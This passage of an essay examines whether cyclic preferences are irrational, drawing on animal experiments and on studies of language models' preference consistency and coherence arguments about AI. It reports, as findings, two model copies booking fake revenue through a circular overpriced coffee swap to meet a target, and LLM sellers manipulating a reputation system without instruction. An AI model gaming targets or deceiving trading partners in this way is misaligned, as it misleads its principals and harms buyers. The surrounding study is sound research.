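An animal's circular choices are evidence of cyclic preferences only if its preferences stayed the same throughout. Davidson and his co-authors raised the same worry about people's successive choices.

The problem is worse with animals, because the experiment often changes their state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) explains that an option's value to an animal depends on both the option and the animal's state. Suppose a hungry bird ranks three foods A, B, C, and a full one ranks them C, B, A. If an experimenter tests A against B and B against C while the bird is hungry, and C against A once it is full, its choices will form a cycle even though its ranking was transitive in each state.

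No exploiter could use such a cycle the way the dean uses Mr. S.'s. The bird would accept the swap back to C only after eating, and by then it would no longer accept the other swaps. Someone who controlled its meals might do better, but the bird would then resemble the nobleman, whose preferences change between choices.

The worms' circle is harder to explain away, since it doesn't depend on differences between worms. The 2019 paper's title attributes it to uneven effects within single sensory neurons. If one odour changes how strongly a worm senses another, the same odour may smell different to the worm in different pairs. The worm would then resemble Maurice, for whom staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. But a worm, unlike Maurice, can't give a reason for treating the two cases differently, so the comparison leaves it unclear whether the worm has cyclic preferences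 or no stable preferences at all.

### Losing in the laboratory and gaining in the wild

Even a clear loss in an experiment doesn't show that selection will act against the behaviour that caused it. In Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik's *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), starlings chose between options with different chances of a delayed reward. When one option signalled straight away whether the reward was coming, they strongly preferred it, even though it produced the reward less often and they couldn't use the information. When the signal came just before the reward was due, they had no such preference.

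The birds' preference was losing them food, but Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the same preference would gain them food if they could use what they learned, as a predator does when it gives up a chase once the prey has clearly escaped. Suppose that a full chase takes ten minutes. One kind of chase succeeds half the time, and the predator learns the outcome only at the end. The other kind succeeds one time in five, but the predator can tell at once if it will fail.

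| Kind of chase | Minutes per catch if the predator can give up | Minutes per catch if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time, outcome known at the end | 20 | 20 |
| Succeeds one time in five, outcome known at once | 10 | 50 |

In the wild, a predator would catch twice as much by preferring the second kind of chase. The same preference would more than halve its catch in an experiment that made it wait out every failed chase. This example ignores the time it takes to find prey. The starlings' preference isn't cyclic, but the same point applies to cyclic preferences. An experimenter who used the moth and the snail to exploit the bird would show that its rule can make it lose food, but not that the rule does so in the wild.

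### What survival says about rationality

Huneman and Martens distinguish economic rationality, which consists in obeying the axioms of rational choice theory, such as transitivity, from biological rationality, which natural selection defines. They list starlings, hummingbirds, amoebas and honeybees among the species that violate some requirement of economic rationality. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025), a study of a different bias, states that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence".

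If a preference can be rational in one of the two senses and not the other, then even if selection makes cyclic preferences rare, that does not show they are irrational. Selection also works against a wish to have no children, but few people would call that wish irrational on the grounds that those who have it leave no descendants. Nor does a preference become rational because selection preserves it. A person's terror of harmless spiders might be inherited from ancestors who lived among dangerous ones, and it would still be unreasonable.

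On the symptomatic reading, then, it makes no difference how many creatures have cyclic preferences or how well they do. If Mr. S.'s three preferences contradict one another, they would still do so if everyone shared them and prospered. The bird does raise the question, for this view, of whether cyclic choices reveal cyclic preferences, but that question would arise however well the bird did.

The market models and animal studies matter more to the pragmatic reading, on which cycles are irrational because they will probably cause losses. This evidence can help show how large the losses are, which varies with the surroundings. Laibson's consumer loses a third of a unit to a single trader and nothing to competing ones, and the bird that chooses in a circle eats more than any bird with a consistent ranking. On this reading, the same rule for choosing prey would be rational in the forest but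 irrational in a laboratory where an experimenter kept offering swaps.

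## AI systems under training, redesign and competition

Natural selection may need thousands of generations to remove a habit that makes an animal lose a little food, but the makers of an AI system can change a similar habit in the next version, and a capable system might one day change itself. Writers on AI have therefore used money pumps to predict that advanced systems will lose any cyclic preferences they start with. They rely on coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, will give up something it values and get nothing in return.

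### How a loss could change a system

Coherence arguments won't "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures", as Grace (2021) remarks in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes three routes by which they could still matter:

1. The system has an incentive to reform its own preferences.
2. Its designers, or a training process that rewards success, have an incentive to make it coherent.
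3. Coherent systems have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a better membership with morning classes. Finally, it accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings.

| Deal | Price per week | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $5 | The gym, without morning classes |
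| Better | $7 | The gym, with morning classes |
| Evenings only | $6 | The gym in the evenings |

If the basic membership already covered evenings, the assistant is now wasting $1 a week, or $52 a year. Its preferences form a cycle. It prefers the better deal to the basic one, the evening deal to the better one, and the basic deal to the evening one because the basic deal leaves its user with more money. Grace traces the problem to uneven weights. The assistant treats morning classes as worth at least $2 when it adds them, but gives them up, along with the rest of the day, for $1.

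Grace is also the main author of AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which sets out the conditions for a system to reform its own preferences. The system must be able to detect its incoherence and change its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of loss must motivate the system to become coherent. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

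### Circular trades without circular preferences

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Something that just twitches on the ground maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped, because they wanted to visit Paris. The gym assistant might enjoy agreeing to offers, or might have wanted that exact series of deals. If every behaviour can count as coherent, knowing that a system will be coherent doesn't help us predict what it will do.

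AI agents have made circular trades for ordinary reasons. *CoffeeBench* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, run coffee businesses. Two copies of the model GPT-6 Astra each managed a roasting firm with a revenue target of $20,000. Each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. The firms had as much coffee as before and owed each other equal sums, but each had booked $30,000 in revenue. Someone who watched only the coffee might suspect a money pump, but the agents wanted the revenue and got it. (Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same target, declined the swap because it had no real economic substance.)

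Grace replies to Shah that behaviour which looks coherent from outside may not be, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and their car will probably move once they resolve it. Similarly, if the assistant really wants a good membership at a low price, it has a reason to stop wasting $1 a week, even if an observer could invent a desire that its purchases satisfied.

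This seems right about cycles, since circular trades are evidence of cyclic preferences but not proof of them. But it requires some way of telling what a system actually prefers. Grace admits that this is unclear, and suggests that a preference is something that tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That definition again relies on behaviour, but a wide range of behaviour can rule out many of the invented desires. For example, an assistant that simply liked agreeing to things would also accept a price rise to $9 with no added benefit.

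Shah has since explained that he was arguing against the claim that any intelligent system must have goals. He accepts that coherence arguments make sense for a system that already cares about something. A system with cyclic preferences already cares about something, so his objection mostly doesn't affect the prediction about cycles.

### Whether the agent would see its loss as a fault

Grace isn't sure that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. Suppose an agent considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It will buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, which leaves it a dollar poorer, but it has no settled standard for judging that outcome worse. Because it considered both trades fair, it could conclude that losing a dollar makes no difference. AI Impacts notes that an agent might even infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to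 a series of exchanges that are each good.

Language models can have inconsistent valuations. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models to see whether each model's answers to different kinds of question fitted a single set of dollar values. None of the models' answers did, and the inconsistencies sometimes reversed which of two offers a model preferred.

The doubt has a partial answer when the preferences are strict. The dean's victim directly prefers his contract (A) to the same contract minus $20 (A-minus). To conclude that the payment was an improvement, he would have to start from his preferences for A-minus over B, B over C, and C over A, and infer by transitivity that A-minus is better than A. If he accepts transitivity, he already has a reason to give up one of his preferences. If he rejects it, he can go on regarding the payment as a loss.

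An agent that sees the loss still can't tell from it which preference to change, or whether to change any. It could instead learn to refuse the last swap, as a trader who sees through the dean's scheme can. An easy precaution against one narrow money pump would also remove much of the pressure to change the agent's preferences.

Whether the agent removes its cyclic preferences may therefore depend on how it understands its loss. An agent that accepts the pragmatic reading may reasonably keep them when exploiters are rare, but one that accepts the symptomatic reading still has a reason to remove them.

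Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, gave the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sets of six cards from the game Dominion and asked which card in each pair the model would rather have. They then showed the model a cycle in its answers and asked whether it wanted to remove it. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and it chose to remove them every time under all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so.

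GPT-4 had lost nothing through its cycles, so its answers fit the symptomatic reading better than the pragmatic one. But it only had to answer that it would remove them, and it was probably trained on many texts that call such preferences irrational. The cards are also only a means of winning the game, so a cycle among them probably reflects a mistake about which card helps most. Such a cycle is easier to give up than one among things wanted for their own sake.

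### What makers and rivals need

Redesign and competition don't depend on what the system thinks of its own preferences. If an assistant overpays for gym memberships, its users will complain or switch to a better one, even if the assistant is content with every deal.

| Route | What has to happen | Whether it needs real losses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reform | The system regards the cycle, or the losses it leads to, as a fault | Not if it objects to the cycle itself |
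| Redesign or training | Losses give the makers a reason to change the system, or lower its score in training | Yes |
| Competition | Losses cost the system money or users that its rivals keep | Yes |

These losses don't require an exploiter in the strict sense, because a poor score in training can have the same effect. As with animals, though, removing a cycle wouldn't show that it was irrational.

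Software copies can make reform far more worthwhile than it was for the candidate with the honest dean. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users and wastes $52 a year for each of them. Together they lose $5.2 million a year, and a single round of retraining could put a stop to it. The same scale helps exploiters, since a pump that works on one copy will probably work on the others. (The number of users is invented.)

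However, AI Impacts points out that makers want an AI system's preferences to match their own, and the system may become more coherent only as a side effect. Grace gives the example of an AI that buys a red ball for $15 because it is Tuesday, although its owner wouldn't pay $13. The AI may be coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner still has a reason to change it. Conversely, Mr. S. might want an assistant that shares his three cyclic preferences about academic posts.

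Some developers work around cycles instead of removing them. Developers often train a language model using a second model, the judge, to compare possible answers, and the judge's preferences can form a cycle. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) proposes a training method that still works when they do. It builds on methods for finding the policy whose answers the judge prefers most often when compared with those of its strongest rival. For example, if three answers beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, such a policy can give each answer a third of the time.

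### Predicting coherence and requiring it

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objects to AI safety writers using money pumps to predict that advanced systems will satisfy certain axioms. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy those axioms, but a system could fall short of what rationality requires, so the prediction needs its own support.

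Many writers look for that support in mathematical theorems. But according to Thornley, none of the theorems they cite shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to lose something for nothing. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, doesn't involve exploitation and shows only that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on possibly false assumptions about how agents choose.

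In the discussion that followed, a critic raised the usual money pump, in which the agent pays a penny for each swap. Thornley answered that this pump supports only acyclicity, not transitivity. His criticism therefore mainly limits what else money pumps can be used to prove, and does less to defend cyclic preferences. Even for cycles, though, the prediction of exploitation assumes that the system won't adopt a policy that stops it from completing the pump.

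One reader replied that money pumps are the most convincing coherence arguments because they are essentially small selection theorems for agents in adversarial environments. On this view, a money pump shows what will happen to an agent with certain preferences in such an environment, whether or not those preferences are irrational.

This is a better basis than a claim about rationality for predicting that AI systems will have acyclic preferences, but the prediction applies only to hostile environments. It gives no reason to expect acyclic preferences in a system that only answers questions.

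### How often language models' preferences form cycles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models' preferences form cycles. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders, then sampled groups of three outcomes and checked whether the choices formed a cycle. Cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the groups formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce.

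Even so, a model could have many cycles. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so if only 0.1 per cent of these triples were cyclic, the model would have about 20,000 cycles. An exploiter needs only one cycle whose options it can trade.

The models in that study only had to state a preference, whereas Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of jobs such as alphabetical sorting, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, whose preferences were also stronger. The trend therefore also held when choices had a consequence for the model, although the only consequence was which task it had to do.

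In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute the claim that models' preferences become more coherent with scale. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it instead prefers B to the improved version, but prefers the improved version to A, its preferences form a cycle.

They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models compared each version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given outcome and comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the time. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest version was not the most consistent:

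| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped models of every size in this family, but the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent when it reasoned.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Ajayi and colleagues used a much stricter test. One changed answer out of 20 can make a model fail, even if it still prefers the same option overall. A model must also get six steps right for each set of seven versions. If it had a 92 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would pass only about 60 per cent of the time. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of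 the time. So three-way cycles among very different outcomes may well be rare, as Mazeika and colleagues found, but a model's size alone is a poor guide to how consistently it treats similar outcomes.

How often models form cycles also depends on the kind of choice. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when language models judged long answers to the same question, GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models compared here, had a cycle rate of 4.7 per cent, against 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. Answers to the same question are probably harder to rank than a kayak and a fall in world poverty.

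*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows that a model can have few cyclic preferences and still lack an overall ranking. It tested whether models' choices between moral violations fitted a ranking of seven principles, such as authority. For the four most severe groups of violations, each presented in two orders, Llama 4 had a consistent ranking in only one of eight cases. In each of the other seven, only one or two of the 35 possible sets of three principles formed a cycle (3 to 6 per cent).

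Some recent models seem to have a single ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models on each of four subjects, such as religion and animals. On average, the rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models passed checks for transitivity. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, did about as well as the rest.

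As its title suggests, that paper is mainly about a gap between what models prefer and what they do. Such a gap would matter for money pumps because they work only on agents that will give something up to get what they prefer.

### What made the cycles rarer

Mazeika and colleagues tested finished models and did not expose them to an exploiter, so their finding that larger models have fewer cyclic preferences is no evidence that losses from exploitation removed the cycles. They suggest that training on overlapping text makes the values of larger models more alike. That would explain why the models agree with one another, but not why each of them has fewer cycles.

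Larger models may show fewer cycles partly because they are more decisive. A model with no real preference between two options often always picks the one labelled "A", or always the one labelled "B", so it comes out as indifferent when researchers average over both orders. Small chance differences between options it hardly distinguishes can then produce cycles. As models become more decisive, these cycles would disappear without anyone having corrected a preference.

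Training can also favour transitivity directly. Developers often use people's comparisons of answers to build a reward model, which gives each answer a number, and then train the language model to produce answers with higher numbers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains why the standard kind of reward model can't represent a cycle. The probability that it prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If A has a higher number than B, and B a higher number than C, then A must have a higher number than C. The people who made the comparisons might have cyclic preferences, but the reward model would still put the answers in order. (The paper also describes another kind of model, which gives each answer a list of numbers and can represent cycles.)

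Transitivity can arise this way without an exploiter or a loss. But the training applies to answers, and a model trained to rank answers consistently might not consistently rank other things, such as kayaks and poverty rates. Mazeika and colleagues likewise warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values.

Ajayi and colleagues tested two versions of GLM-4.5. The version that had only learned to predict text passed their test 10.1 per cent of the time, while the fully trained version, answering without reasoning, passed 79.5 per cent of the time. This gap may exaggerate the effect of the later training, because the researchers scored the first version by its probabilities, so even tiny dips could count as failures. By a more forgiving measure of whether a version favoured options more as their quality rose, the first version did as well as the fully trained one.

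### Several rankings in one model

Random errors don't seem to explain all the cycles that remain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking with random noise could explain the models' choices.

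Chawla and colleagues suggest that an AI model may contain several rankings, each of them transitive, and draw on different ones at different times. It could have acquired them from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and later from the feedback of many raters. In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the AI models behave as if they had several rankings, not that they have found these rankings inside the models.

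Models also gave cyclic answers when asked which of two American cities has more people. A cycle here can only be a mistake, so cyclic answers do not always reflect cyclic preferences. One model seemed to combine a ranking that put Denver third in the country with one that put it 41st.

An exploiter could still profit from a model that switches between rankings. Suppose a model is equally likely to use the ranking A, B, C, the ranking B, C, A or the ranking C, A, B, and picks one afresh for each offer. These same rankings could make a group of worms choose in a circle. If the dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, the model will accept each offer with probability two-thirds, because two of the three rankings favour each trade. By repeating any offer the model refuses, he can complete the circle in an average of 4.5 offers and collect $60.

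The model then loses money even though none of its rankings is cyclic, much as the married couple did even though each spouse was consistent. It also resembles the person Davidson and his co-authors worried about, whose ranking changes from one choice to the next. If the losses led its makers to redesign it, they could keep all three rankings and make the model stick to one for the whole conversation.

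### What exploiters of AI agents look for

AI systems may meet more exploiters as they begin to trade with one another. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language models acted as sellers in a simulated online market where buyers relied on sellers' reputations. The sellers exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to. Tests detected manipulation 43 per cent of the time in the early rounds, before buyers' monitoring worked properly.

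These sellers profited from what the buyers didn't know, like the skipper who sold trips he knew he would cancel. Buyers who lost money this way would benefit from better information about sellers, but not from removing cycles in their preferences.

Even an exploiter who knows no more than a model does might profit more easily from the model's sensitivity to labels than from a cycle in its preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that several models made coherent choices about economic matters, but often treated identical investment portfolios differently when the researchers changed their labels or positions. If a model will pay to replace a portfolio with the same one under another name, an exploiter can profit without finding three options that form a cycle. Such losses would give developers a reason to make the model ignore labels, but that change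 could leave any cycles in place.
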